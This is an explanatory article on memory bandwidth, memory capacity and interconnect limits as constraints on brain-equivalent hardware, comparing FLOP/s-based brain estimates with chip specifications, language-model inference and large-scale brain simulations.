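# Memory Bandwidth and Communication as Limits on Brain-Equivalent Hardware

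## Why might a machine with enough FLOP/s still fall short of the brain?

Brain-equivalent hardware is computer hardware that could match the human brain at cognitive tasks if it had the right software. To estimate when it would arrive, forecasters of advanced AI such as Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil have usually compared brains with computers using only floating point operations per second (FLOP/s), the rate at which a machine does arithmetic. One objection is that a computer also has to store data, fetch it and send it between its parts. If it does any of these too slowly, its arithmetic units sit idle, and it may fall short of the brain even with the FLOP/s thought necessary to match it.

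### From neurons to FLOP/s

The human brain has roughly 10¹¹ (a hundred billion) neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. A neuron signals by firing a spike, a brief electrical pulse that travels along a fibre to junctions with other neurons, called synapses. There, the spike can release chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of that effect is the synapse's weight, which changes with experience. Most estimates give each neuron between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses, or 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ in the whole brain.

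How often neurons fire is less certain. Some can exceed 100 spikes a second, but each spike uses energy, and the brain's energy supply is too small to sustain an average near that. The research group AI Impacts put the average at 0.1 to 2 spikes a second. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith 2020), a report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), used 0.1 to 1. Multiplying by the number of synapses gives 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ spike arrivals at synapses each second.

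The next step is to estimate how many operations each event requires. In the simplest model, an event takes one operation, which adds the synapse's weight to the voltage of the receiving neuron. Allowing up to a hundred operations, to leave room for complications, gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Carlsmith explained in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020) that this range also covers a variety of simplified models of when a neuron fires. He compared it with estimates from artificial vision systems and from the physics of energy use, and looked briefly at a "communication method" that starts from how much information the brain moves. He concluded that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, given the right software, and that more than 10²¹ is unlikely (under 10%) to be needed. Carlsmith called these numbers back-of-the-envelope,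 and they differ by six orders of magnitude.

A single chip can already exceed the FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough. NVIDIA lists its H100, an AI chip released in 2022, at 3.96 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. That figure depends on skipping zeros. The ordinary ("dense") rate is half of it, about 2 × 10¹⁵, which is still about twice Carlsmith's figure.

### Four things the figure leaves out

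A FLOP/s figure does not measure memory capacity, the number of bytes a machine can hold where its processors can reach them quickly. An H100 holds 80 gigabytes. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, which take up 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. The H100 therefore has more than enough FLOP/s to run GPT-3 but can hold less than a quarter of its weights.

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which bytes move between a chip's memory and its arithmetic units, which is 3.35 terabytes a second on the H100. A program spread over several chips also depends on the interconnect, the links between the chips, which is slower. The H100's fastest interconnect carries 900 gigabytes a second. Latency is the delay before a piece of data arrives, however small it is. Widening a link lets more bytes through at once but does little to speed up a short message that another chip is waiting for.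 *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) argues that interconnect latency matters more than interconnect bandwidth when language models generate text, because the models are too big for one chip and the chips exchange small messages very often.

Engineers have a simple rule for how far bandwidth holds arithmetic back. It needs one more quantity, arithmetic intensity, which is the number of operations a program performs for each byte it fetches from memory. In the form that Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give it:

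attainable FLOP/s = the lesser of (peak FLOP/s) and (memory bandwidth × arithmetic intensity)

The second term is bytes per second times operations per byte, which also gives operations per second. Dividing a chip's peak FLOP/s by its bandwidth gives the intensity at which the two terms are equal. Programs below that intensity are memory-bound, so faster arithmetic units would not speed them up, while programs above it are compute-bound and would not benefit from extra bandwidth.

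The rule gives an upper limit on speed, which assumes that the chip fetches the next data while it processes the current data. In the "All About Rooflines" chapter of *How To Scale Your Model* (2025), Jacob Austin and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that without this overlap the job takes at most twice as long. They add that an H100 usually reaches only 80 to 85% of its stated peak even when bandwidth isn't the limit.

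### A model on twenty chips

An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference*, gives an example in which memory bandwidth limits speed far more than arithmetic does. A language model with 1.6 trillion weights of one byte each occupies 1.6 terabytes, so it needs at least twenty H100 chips. To produce one token (a word or a piece of a word), the machine uses each weight in one multiplication and one addition, for a total of 3.2 trillion operations. The essay uses a figure of 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, so twenty chips finish the arithmetic in about 0.05 milliseconds. But the machine also has to read every weight from memory. At 3 terabytes a second per chip, or 60 for the whole machine, that takes about 27 milliseconds, so the arithmetic units are busy for only 0.2% of the time.

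Put as speed, the arithmetic would allow nearly 19,000 tokens a second and the memory allows 37.

The essay somewhat overstates the chip's arithmetic rate, but correcting the figures doesn't substantially change the result. With NVIDIA's dense rate and exact bandwidth, the times become 0.08 and 24 milliseconds, and utilisation (the share of peak FLOP/s that the program achieves) rises to about 0.3%.

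The usual remedy is batching. If a hundred people are using the model at once, the machine can fetch each weight once and apply it to all hundred requests. Fetching still takes 27 milliseconds, but the arithmetic now takes about 5, so utilisation rises to about 20%. The two times would be equal at around 500 users on the essay's figures, or around 300 on NVIDIA's. One user's requests cannot fill the batch, because each new token depends on the ones before it.

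Batching has limits. Each conversation has its own store of intermediate results, the key-value cache, which the machine must reread for every token and cannot share between users. Patel and Singh calculate that for one small model, LLaMA-2 7B, a conversation of 128,000 tokens would need 69 gigabytes of cache, compared with 13 gigabytes for the weights. (The model does not accept conversations that long; the figure illustrates the scaling.) Large batches also require many simultaneous users. *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips* (Yuan and Long, 2026) reports that GPUs, the usual chips for AI, use a single-digit percentage of their arithmetic capacity while generating text, and that operators recover the rest only on clusters of 96 to 320 GPUs serving thousands of people at once. Larger batches also slow the output each user receives. *Inference economics of language models* (Erdil, 2025) models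 arithmetic, memory bandwidth, network bandwidth and latency together to map the trade-off between cost per token and speed.

Newer chips have not closed the gap. The figures below are for dense 8-bit arithmetic. The H100 and Rubin numbers come from NVIDIA, and the other two come from Patel and Singh. The last column is peak FLOP/s divided by memory bandwidth.

| Chip | Peak FLOP/s | Memory | Memory bandwidth | FLOP per byte to stay busy |
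|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 (2022) | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | 80 GB | 3.35 TB/s | 590 |
| Google Ironwood (2025) | 4.6 × 10¹⁵ | 192 GB | 7.4 TB/s | 630 |
| Amazon Trainium3 (2025) | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 144 GB | 4.9 TB/s | 510 |
| NVIDIA Rubin (2026) | 17.5 × 10¹⁵ | 288 GB | 19.2 TB/s | 910 |

The last column depends on the number format. NVIDIA rates Rubin at 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 210 operations per byte, which is lower than the H100's 295. The required number of operations per byte is several times higher for the links between chips. Rubin's fastest links carry 3 terabytes a second, so a program would have to do more than 5,800 8-bit operations for each byte it sent.

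### What this means for a brain

Carlsmith's simplest model of a synapse has a very low arithmetic intensity, because for each spike the machine fetches one weight and does one addition. If the weight takes a byte, that is one operation per byte, on chips that need five hundred or more to reach peak speed. An H100 running this model would process about 3.4 × 10¹² events a second, less than 0.2% of its peak. The brain's 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ events a second would then take the memory bandwidth of roughly 3 to 300 H100s, although half of one chip could do the arithmetic at the top of that range. This estimate ignores whether the weights would fit in memory and the work of looking up where each spike has to go.

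The gap narrows if synapses are more complicated than this. If each event takes a hundred operations, the top of the range becomes 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. About 50 H100s could do that much arithmetic, but it would still take 300 to supply the bandwidth. So bandwidth matters most, relative to arithmetic, if the low FLOP/s estimates are right.

Batching might not help a machine limited by memory bandwidth. A single artificial brain is a batch of one. Many copies could share each weight fetched from memory, but only while their weights stayed identical, and a brain's weights change as it learns. *How To Scale Your Model* includes an exercise in which each member of the batch has its own weights, and the arithmetic intensity is about 2 operations per byte regardless of batch size.

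All of this assumes that the machine reproduces the brain's network synapse by synapse. Carlsmith asked how many FLOP/s would suffice to perform the brain's tasks by any means. He compares this to estimating how many bricks a bridge would need when the only known example is an old steel one. The brick bridge must do the same job, but it need not copy the steel one girder by girder. Similarly, a system that only has to match the brain's performance might have far fewer weights, use each weight many times per fetch, or lay the weights out in whatever order suits the chip. The objection is much weaker against such a system, but it still applies, since the language models in the previous section don't copy the brain and still run into the memory limit.

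### How much the objection claims

The mildest objection is that FLOP/s estimates are incomplete, which is not in dispute. Carlsmith's report, in its section on the basics of FLOP/s, calls the narrow focus on them a key limitation and says they are often not the bottleneck in AI and brain modelling. To isolate the arithmetic, the report assumes that a machine has enough of every other resource to keep all its FLOP/s in use without significant overheads, but not so much that it could, for example, look up every answer in memory instead of computing it. Carlsmith therefore concludes that the estimates alone cannot show which actual computers could match a human, even to someone who accepts them. Readers can easily miss this caveat when a chart sets brain estimates beside the FLOP/s of real machines, as one in the report's summary does.

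A bolder version of the argument is that a machine with the brain's FLOP/s would run too slowly. Whether that is true depends on the machine and the program. In the twenty-chip case, the machine is too slow by a factor of several hundred. But the claim can be false on the same hardware. When a language model processes a prompt, it handles all the tokens together and uses each weight many times per fetch, so it is often compute-bound. We can't determine from a FLOP/s estimate whether brain-like performance would be more like processing a prompt or generating text.

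The boldest version of the argument is that brain-equivalent hardware will arrive later than FLOP/s trends suggest, so forecasts that rest on brain compute, such as Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" framework, should predict later dates. This follows only if memory limits are expensive to overcome and forecasters have not already allowed for them. The hardware record gives the first condition some support. Ma and Patterson report that the 64-bit FLOP/s of NVIDIA's GPUs rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth rose 17-fold. They also report that each unit of capacity or bandwidth in the fast memory these chips use cost about 35% more in 2025 than in 2023.

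But the balance between arithmetic and memory is partly a design choice. Groq put all of its chip's memory on the chip and got about 80 terabytes a second, so the chip needs only about nine 8-bit operations per byte to stay busy. However, each chip holds only 230 megabytes. Patel and Singh report that serving a model with 70 billion weights takes some 576 chips, which give each user roughly ten times the speed of an H100. Ma and Patterson regard this kind of memory as insufficient by itself for large language models and note that Groq later had to add external memory. Designers can therefore get more bandwidth by using more chips, and how far the dates move depends on how many more a brain-equivalent machine would need.

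## Does Carlsmith's communication method answer the objection?

Carlsmith's communication method infers how many FLOP/s would match the brain from how much information the brain sends, and how far. Carlsmith sets it out as an argument with two premises:

1. The brain's communication bandwidth has profile X (so many bytes a second over long distances, so many over short ones).
2. If the brain has profile X, then Y FLOP/s is probably enough to match its task performance.

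The method is appealing because spikes are easier to count than operations. Nobody knows in detail how the brain represents its computations, so a figure for operations per second depends on a guess about how much computation each neuron performs. But nearly all long-distance signals in the brain travel as spikes along axons, neurons' output fibres, and researchers can estimate how much information a spike carries.

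Carlsmith reports two ways of filling in X and Y, one from the AI researcher Paul Christiano and one from AI Impacts. He had not vetted either and discussed them mostly to prompt further work. Christiano's suggests 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less, while AI Impacts' suggests 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

### Christiano's estimate

Christiano's figures come from Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020*, notes on his conversations with Carlsmith. Suppose a neuron fires about once a second and the timing of the spike matters to the nearest millisecond. The spike could fall in any of 1,000 slots, so it carries about 10 bits (log₂ 1,000). The timing assumption makes little difference, since precision to the microsecond would only double the figure to about 20 bits.

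Christiano then used estimates of the total length of the brain's wiring. About 10⁸ axons cross the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and they make up a significant fraction of all axon length. At 10 bits a second each, they carry about 10⁸ bytes a second. He put the bound for all communication across the brain at 10⁹ bytes a second, to allow for the other long axons. For short distances, where each neuron can reach about ten million others, he put it at 10¹¹ bytes a second. A simpler calculation gives the same answer, since 10¹¹ neurons sending 10 bits a second each produce 10¹² bits, or slightly over 10¹¹ bytes, a second.

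He compared these figures with the V100, an NVIDIA chip two generations older than the H100. Carlsmith added the last two rows below.

| | V100 | Human brain |
|---|---|---|
| Short-distance communication | 10¹² bytes/s (memory bandwidth) | 10¹¹ bytes/s |
| Long-distance communication | 3 × 10¹¹ bytes/s (links off the chip) | 10⁹ bytes/s |
| Computation | 10¹⁴ FLOP/s | ? |
| Memory | 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses, over 5 bits each |
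| Power | 300 watts | 20 watts |

The V100 is ahead of the brain in communication by a factor of 10 over short distances and 300 over long ones. To turn this into an estimate of FLOP/s, Christiano argues that if two computers are comparable on the one dimension you can measure, your median guess should be that they are comparable on the others too. In Carlsmith's analogy, if all you know is that Bob's cheesecake crusts are about as good as Maria's, your best guess is that his fillings are too. By this reasoning, the brain probably does no more computation than the V100, which gives 10¹⁴ FLOP/s or less.

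The same argument, applied to the same chip, gives answers that differ by a factor of thousands depending on whether it starts from the brain's bandwidth or its memory capacity. If each synapse stores about a byte, the brain's memory is 100 to 1,000 terabytes, and matching it would take roughly 3,000 to 30,000 V100s. Carlsmith notes that this suggests a corresponding increase in the FLOP/s attributed to the brain. Multiplying the number of V100s by the FLOP/s of each gives 3 × 10¹⁷ to 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The brain also compares favourably on power.

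Christiano thought the bandwidth figures were comparable because a V100's memory roughly matches the information in the synapses that short-distance connections can reach. Ten million neurons have 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ synapses, and a V100 holds 3 × 10¹⁰ bytes, so the two do roughly match. But this equates one V100 with a small patch of brain, and he compared the long-distance connections to those in a cluster of V100s.

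### AI Impacts' estimate

AI Impacts measured communication in traversed edges per second (TEPS), a supercomputing benchmark of how fast a computer can follow the links (edges) between points (vertices) in a large graph. The computer builds a random graph, picks 64 starting points, and searches outward from each until it has reached every vertex it can. The graph's data is spread across the machine's memory, so the score depends heavily on memory bandwidth and interconnect, and hardly at all on arithmetic.

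A brain cannot run the benchmark, but it is already a graph, with neurons as vertices and synapses as edges. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS* (2015) treats each spike that passes through a synapse as one traversal:

(1.8 to 3.2 × 10¹⁴ synapses) × (0.1 to 2 spikes a second) = 1.8 × 10¹³ to 6.4 × 10¹⁴ TEPS

The calculation ignores communication inside neurons and assumes that a traversal conveys as much as a spike and that the graph's shape makes little difference. A vertex in the benchmark has 32 links on average, whereas AI Impacts estimates that a neuron has 3,600 to 6,400, counting incoming and outgoing links. The group expected this difference to matter only slightly, and thought random graphs were probably harder to search than the brain's graph, which may have more local connections.

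For the second premise, AI Impacts looked at eight top supercomputers and found a fairly consistent ratio of 500 to 600 FLOP/s per TEPS. If the brain has the same ratio, it performs the equivalent of about 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s.

The earlier ratio between FLOP/s and TEPS no longer holds. Graph500, which ranks computers by TEPS, lists three large machines whose FLOP/s are also known. Carlsmith gives the FLOP/s for Fugaku, in Japan, and TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) places the American machines Aurora and Frontier above 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The last column applies each machine's ratio to AI Impacts' TEPS range for the brain.

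| Machine | FLOP/s | TEPS | FLOP/s per TEPS | Implied FLOP/s for the brain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts' eight | – | – | 500–600 | 10¹⁶ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Fugaku | 4 × 10¹⁷ | 2.0 × 10¹⁴ | 2,000 | 4 × 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ |
| Aurora | 10¹⁸ | 6.9 × 10¹³ | 14,000 | 3 × 10¹⁷ to 9 × 10¹⁸ |
| Frontier | 10¹⁸ | 3.0 × 10¹³ | 34,000 | 6 × 10¹⁷ to 2 × 10¹⁹ |

The brain's implied FLOP/s rose by a factor of up to 60 between 2015 and 2025, although the brain did not change, because engineers added arithmetic to hardware faster than communication. Christiano had warned of this problem, noting that CPUs had less computation per unit of communication than GPUs and that CPU-like ratios would give very low estimates for the brain. Carlsmith's own objections include that the ratio changes over time, that the best balance varies between tasks, and that evolution worked under different constraints from human designers.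 For these reasons, the second premise looks much weaker than the first.

### The 2015 price forecast

AI Impacts also used TEPS to forecast when hardware comparable to the brain would become affordable. In 2015 a billion TEPS cost about $0.26 an hour, so hardware matching the brain's TEPS would have cost $4,700 to $170,000 an hour. The group assumed that TEPS per dollar grew tenfold every four years, which Grace (2015) called a "fairly wild guess" in *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity*. At that rate the price would fall below $100 an hour between 2022 and 2029.

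The fastest machines have moved well up into AI Impacts' range for the brain. In 2015 the record was 2.3 × 10¹³ TEPS, near the bottom of the range. By June 2025 Fugaku held the record with 2.04 × 10¹⁴, according to RIKEN (2025), the institute that runs it. That November a cluster of 8,192 H100s at the cloud company CoreWeave took first place with 4.1 × 10¹⁴, according to NVIDIA. The top of the range is only about 1.6 times higher.

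Prices have fallen far more slowly than the forecast assumed. Each H100 in the record run contributed about 50 billion TEPS. If TEPS per dollar had grown tenfold every four years, that much would have cost about three cents an hour by November 2025. NVIDIA's account of the run gives no price, but cloud companies charge dollars an hour for an H100. At an illustrative $2 an hour, the bottom of the brain's range would take 360 chips and cost about $700 an hour, and the top would take nearly 13,000 chips and cost about $26,000 an hour. At that rate, the price of a TEPS fell roughly sixfold in a decade, while the forecast implied a fall of about 400-fold. The comparison is loose because a rental price includes the cloud company's margin, but no ordinary margin would explain a gap that large. The bottom of the range has therefore missed its 2022 date, and the top would need a 260-fold fall in price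 by 2029.

### Once per neuron or once per synapse?

Christiano and AI Impacts make similar assumptions about the brain, with firing rates of around one spike a second. Their results differ so much because Christiano counts a spike once, when it leaves the neuron, while AI Impacts counts it at every synapse it reaches. AI Impacts' figures imply 1,800 to 3,200 synapses per neuron, so its count is about that many times higher.

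The same chip can therefore look far better or far worse than a brain, depending on the measure. By Christiano's count, one V100 has ten times the brain's short-distance bandwidth. But Graph500 lists a machine with a V100 at 3.2 × 10¹¹ TEPS, and by AI Impacts' count, matching a brain would take between 56 and 2,000 such machines. Even this comparison favors the machine, because it was searching a graph with only about a billion edges, and the brain has over 100,000 times as many.

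Neither source says which count applies to a computer that keeps its weights in separate memory, so this answer is inferred from how such computers work. In the brain, a synapse's weight is stored where the spike arrives. Adam Marblestone, a technical adviser to Open Philanthropy, similarly told Carlsmith that the brain keeps long-term memory and computing in the same place, and that a standard computer architecture, which separates them, might add significant overhead. When a simulated neuron fires, the computer can announce the spike once, but it must then fetch a different weight for each receiving synapse. AI Impacts' count is therefore the one to use for memory bandwidth. At one byte per weight, simulating the brain would need the memory bandwidth of 18 to 640 V100s, whereas Christiano's figure suggests a tenth of one.

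The right count for the links between chips depends on where the weights are. If all the neurons that receive a spike are on the same chip, one message is enough, and Christiano's count is about right. If they are scattered at random over 3,000 chips, each spike has to reach more than a thousand chips, and the traffic comes close to AI Impacts' count. The brain probably falls between these two cases, because many of its connections are short and a sensible layout would keep neighbouring neurons together.

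Real machines also get less out of their bandwidth than this arithmetic assumes. Each H100 in the record run traversed only one edge for every 67 bytes it could have fetched from memory. About 190 H100s would have enough memory bandwidth to match the top of AI Impacts' range, but the benchmark result suggests it would take nearly 13,000. Some of the loss comes from the links between chips, and a brain's more local wiring might reduce it.

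### Whether the method meets the objection

Even an accurate communication estimate would not answer the objection once it was converted into FLOP/s. The resulting figure does not specify bandwidth, so a machine can reach it and still have too little bandwidth. For example, Frontier's 10¹⁸ FLOP/s is above AI Impacts' whole range for the brain. But its 3 × 10¹³ TEPS is near the bottom of the communication range from which those FLOP/s were derived, and the top of that range is about 22 times higher. Carlsmith does not claim that enough FLOP/s would be sufficient, since all his FLOP/s figures assume that a machine has enough of everything else.

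The direct comparison with the V100 answers the objection better because it keeps the bandwidth figures and compares them with a real chip. It still works when counting by synapse, although the number of chips needed rises from one to as many as 640. That is far fewer than the 3,000 to 30,000 V100s needed to hold the brain's weights. A V100 can read its whole memory about 30 times a second, while on AI Impacts' figures the average synapse passes at most two spikes a second. A cluster big enough to store the weights should therefore have more memory bandwidth than it needs, at least on paper.

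This answers the worry about memory bandwidth by accepting that the worry about capacity is right. Three thousand V100s provide 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, 300 times the 10¹⁵ that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough, and most of that computing power would go unused.

Neither route accounts for latency. NVIDIA explains that programs for the benchmark combine many small messages to use the network efficiently, and the record run took about 85 milliseconds to search its 35 trillion edges. A machine running a brain in real time could not wait that long. If spike timing matters to the millisecond, as Christiano assumed, the machine could combine only the messages that build up over a few milliseconds.

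Christiano also suggested a production function, a formula for how much performance each extra unit of computation or communication adds. He started from roughly logarithmic returns to each, with an even split of resources as a reasonable default. If the brain had 10²⁰ FLOP/s and only the communication in the V100 comparison, evolution would seem to have devoted too many resources to computation. Even then, a computer with fewer FLOP/s might match the brain's overall performance by moving more data than the brain can. As an illustration, if performance were log(computation) + log(communication), a computer with a tenth of the brain's computation would match it by having ten times its communication.

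It is unclear whether real programs allow that trade. Extra bandwidth does not speed up a compute-bound program, so the trade would need a different program that replaced arithmetic with stored results or more communication. The idea also applies only to machines that communicate better than the brain. For a machine that communicates worse, the same diminishing returns support the objection, because each additional FLOP/s improves performance less than the one before while communication stays fixed.

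## What runs out first when a machine simulates a brain or holds a brain-sized network?

Memory capacity runs out first when a machine holds one weight for every synapse in the brain. Suppose there are 10¹⁴ synapses, the low end of the usual range, and each weight takes one byte. The weights would then take up 100 terabytes and fill the memory of 1,250 H100s. (This calculation is illustrative, not a published estimate.) Yet a single H100 exceeds the 10¹⁵ FLOP/s that Carlsmith thought would probably be enough.

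Together, the 1,250 chips can read about 4 × 10¹⁵ bytes a second. That is enough if the program reads a synapse's weight only when a spike arrives. AI Impacts' range then implies 2 × 10¹³ to 6 × 10¹⁴ bytes a second, so the chips have at least six times the bandwidth they need. But some programs update every synapse at every time step. With one-millisecond steps, that takes 10¹⁷ bytes a second, about 24 times what the chips can read.

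The shortfall in memory bandwidth is the same for a network of any size that fills its chips' memory. An H100 takes 24 milliseconds to read its whole memory, so a full cluster takes just as long to go through all its synapses. Spreading the same weights over 30,000 mostly empty chips would cut the time to a millisecond.

One byte per synapse is also optimistic. A 2013 simulation on Japan's K computer used 24 bytes for each synapse between excitatory neurons, partly so that synapses could change (Medical Xpress, 2013). At that size, 10¹⁴ synapses would fill the memory of 30,000 H100s.

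### Scattered reads

These bandwidth figures assume that the program uses every byte it fetches. But a processor fetches memory in blocks, typically of 64 bytes. *Understanding Computational Costs of Cellular-Level Brain Tissue Simulations Through Analytical Performance Models* (Cremonesi and Schürmann, 2020) assumes that each access to a synapse fetches a whole block, because nobody can predict which neuron will fire next. If the program needs only one byte of each block, the top of AI Impacts' range rises to 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes a second, ten times what the 1,250 chips can supply.

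The usual remedy is to store all of a neuron's outgoing synapses side by side. A spike then sets off one long read instead of a thousand short ones, and a thousand one-byte weights fit in 16 blocks. But this works only if the receiving neurons are on the same chip. If a neuron's thousand synapses are scattered at random over 1,250 chips, most chips hold one or none, so they have no synapses to group into a longer read.

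Even when the weights are grouped, memory access remains scattered, because the program must add each weight to the voltage of a different neuron, stored somewhere else. Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) group synapses this way in *CerebroSim*, a program for simulating whole brains, and fetch the next synapse while the processor works on the current one. Fetching further ahead slowed the program down because it brought in synapses that weren't needed. They describe spike delivery as mainly memory-bound, even with grouping.

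### Predictions for three kinds of neuron

Cremonesi and Schürmann, of the Blue Brain Project, a Swiss effort to simulate brain tissue, modeled the performance of an 18-core Intel processor and of a cluster of them to predict what would limit three published simulations. The "Brunel" simulation treats each neuron as a single point, and each spike adds a pulse of current. The "Simplified" simulation also treats neurons as points, but the effect of a spike depends on the receiving neuron's voltage. The "Reconstructed" simulation includes each neuron's branching shape.

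The Reconstructed model needs about 37,000 times as many operations per neuron as the Brunel model, but it also moves about 31,000 times as much data. All three models do between 0.13 and 0.27 operations per byte. This weakens the suggestion that more complicated synapses would close the gap between arithmetic and bandwidth. They would if the extra operations reused the same data, but in these models the extra detail requires moving more data.

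The table below scales their counts up to 10¹¹ neurons running in real time, with each input arriving once a second. It shows how many H100s it would take to meet each requirement on its own, at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip.

| Model | Arithmetic | Memory capacity | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brunel | 23 | 340,000 | 30,000 |
| Simplified | 1,700 | 12,500 | 3.9 million |
| Reconstructed | 850,000 | 3.6 million | 930 million |

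The Brunel model, which stores many connections for each neuron, runs out of capacity first. The other two models update their synapses at every step and run out of bandwidth first. Simulators often use 64-bit numbers, which the H100 handles far more slowly, but arithmetic would not be the limit in any row even if the chips were a hundred times slower at it.

The totals are probably too high for a real brain, because the models represent cortex, while about 80% of human neurons are in the cerebellum, where most have far fewer synapses. Programs can also reduce the traffic by advancing one neuron several time steps before moving to the next, so that its data stays in the processor's cache, a small, fast memory beside the arithmetic units. This works only while no new spike could arrive from another neuron. In the Simplified model, one could arrive after a single step, so the method doesn't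 reduce traffic.

Without that method, all three models used over 90% of the processor's memory bandwidth well before all 18 cores were in use. With it, bandwidth still accounted for about 60% of the Reconstructed model's running time, but arithmetic and the caches made up much of the rest. Arithmetic also matters more in networks small enough to fit in the fastest cache.

On large clusters, network latency, not bandwidth, always became the main bottleneck. In the method that Cremonesi and Schürmann modelled, processors pass spikes around a ring, so the number of exchanges grows with the number of processors, however little data each exchange carries. They left out learning, but expected it to make little difference or to worsen the same memory problem, since learning rules also access synapses in an unpredictable order. They concluded that fast, brain-scale simulation on general-purpose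 supercomputers was unlikely in the near future.

### Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain

A machine can get around a lack of memory by doing more arithmetic. In 2005 the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich simulated 10¹¹ neurons and almost 10¹⁵ synapses on 27 ordinary processors. The processors could not store that many synapses, so the program regenerated the wiring at each step. According to his account in *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one second of activity took 50 days to simulate, which is over four million times slower than real time.

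Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, projected that computers could emulate the brain's network of spiking neurons by 2019 if Moore's law continued. Simulations have since reached the brain's number of neurons, but the ones with published speeds run much slower than a brain.

| Simulation | Neurons | Synapses | Hardware | Times slower than real time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Brain (2024) | 86 billion | 47.8 trillion | 14,012 GPUs | 65–119 |
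| Mouse cortex (2025) | 9 million | 26 billion | 145,728 Fugaku nodes | 32 |
| CerebroSim (2026) | 86 billion | 100 trillion | 18,432 LineShine nodes | not reported |

*Simulation and assimilation of the digital human brain* (Lu, Du and colleagues, 2022; published in *Nature Computational Science* in 2024) describes the Digital Brain. GPU memory determined how many neurons fit on each chip. Limits on memory and communication bandwidth kept the average number of inputs per neuron to at most 1,000, although a real neuron can have 10,000. *Digital Twin Brain* (Lu, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), another paper on the same platform, also identifies memory size, memory access and communication as the bottleneck, not computation.

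The Digital Brain ran 65 times slower than real time when its neurons fired about 7 times a second, and 119 times slower when they fired 30 times a second. About four times as many spikes took less than twice as long to simulate, so much of the running time doesn't seem to depend on the number of spikes. Extrapolating linearly to one spike per neuron per second, the top of Carlsmith's range of firing rates, gives a slowdown of about 51 times.

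Each GPU also handled far fewer spikes than its memory bandwidth would allow. At the lower firing rate, it processed about 370 million spike arrivals per second of running time. An H100 could in principle fetch 3.35 trillion one-byte weights per second, 9,000 times as many. The Digital Brain's GPUs were smaller than H100s, with 16 gigabytes of memory each, but that explains only a small part of the difference.

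The mouse simulation used much more detailed neurons, each a tree of connected compartments. UEC (2025), from the Tokyo university whose researchers took part, describes how the team turned data from the Allen Institute into a working model of the cortex. The source for the slowdown is a blog post, *Simulation of How Brain Works* (2025). The program used most of Fugaku but ran at about 2% of the machine's rated FLOP/s, and it simulated only about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as a human brain has.

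CerebroSim sustained 2.4 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s on LineShine, a supercomputer in Shenzhen. That is 24 times Carlsmith's figure but only about 1% of the peak of the nodes it used. The whole-brain model needed at least 4,608 nodes to fit in memory. Those nodes have 2.7 petabytes in total, or about 27 bytes per synapse.

Messages averaged 357 bytes, too small to use the network efficiently. Links approach full speed only with packets of about 4,000 to 8,000 bytes, so sending each message separately would use about 4% of a link's bandwidth. Feng and colleagues combined messages that were going the same way. Because real spikes take time to travel, a simulated spike was not due for 76 time steps on average, so the program could also often send it early, while the processors were busy with other work. These techniques made the whole program 59% to 262% faster than standard methods did. The brain's delays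 therefore give a computer some time to group messages, which eases the latency problem.

Like Izhikevich's simulation, CerebroSim can also regenerate synapses instead of storing them. In a test on less than 1% of the brain, regeneration and a more compact index together cut memory use to 22% of the baseline, with little effect on speed. Regeneration works because the wiring is random and never changes, so the same starting number always produces the same synapses. A brain's weights depend on what it has learned, so a program could not regenerate them this way.

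Simulating neurons in more detail would take a much bigger machine. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) estimates that simulating a human brain with five compartments per neuron would take a cluster about as capable as xAI's Colossus. It adds that the data can exceed the machine's fast memory, and that the links between chips can be the bottleneck even when the data fits.

### One copy or a thousand

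Jacob Cannell, who has written at length about the brain's efficiency, argues that GPUs are better suited to running many copies of a brain-sized network than to running one. By his estimate, a GPU has about as many FLOP/s as the brain but only about a thousandth of its memory and memory bandwidth. Holding one brain-sized network therefore takes around 1,000 GPUs, which together can do far more arithmetic than one copy can use. Batching can use the spare capacity to run about 1,000 copies of the same mind at roughly the brain's speed. The same GPUs cannot instead run one copy 1,000 times faster, and adding more GPUs mostly adds more copies.

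He traces this to conventional chips keeping memory and arithmetic apart, which the brain does not do.

The sizing example supports his claim for a network that uses all its weights at every step. Its chips' memory is as full as in the twenty-chip language model, so here too about 300 copies could share each pass through the weights before arithmetic became the limit.

Sharing weight reads across copies works much less well if the network reads weights only when spikes arrive. If each neuron spikes once a second and each step lasts a millisecond, only one neuron in a thousand fires at each step, and different copies would usually fire different neurons. If 300 copies fired independently, each fetched weight would serve only about 1.2 of them. Such a network would need much less bandwidth per copy, but running more copies would barely improve its efficiency.

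### Are GPUs the wrong kind of machine?

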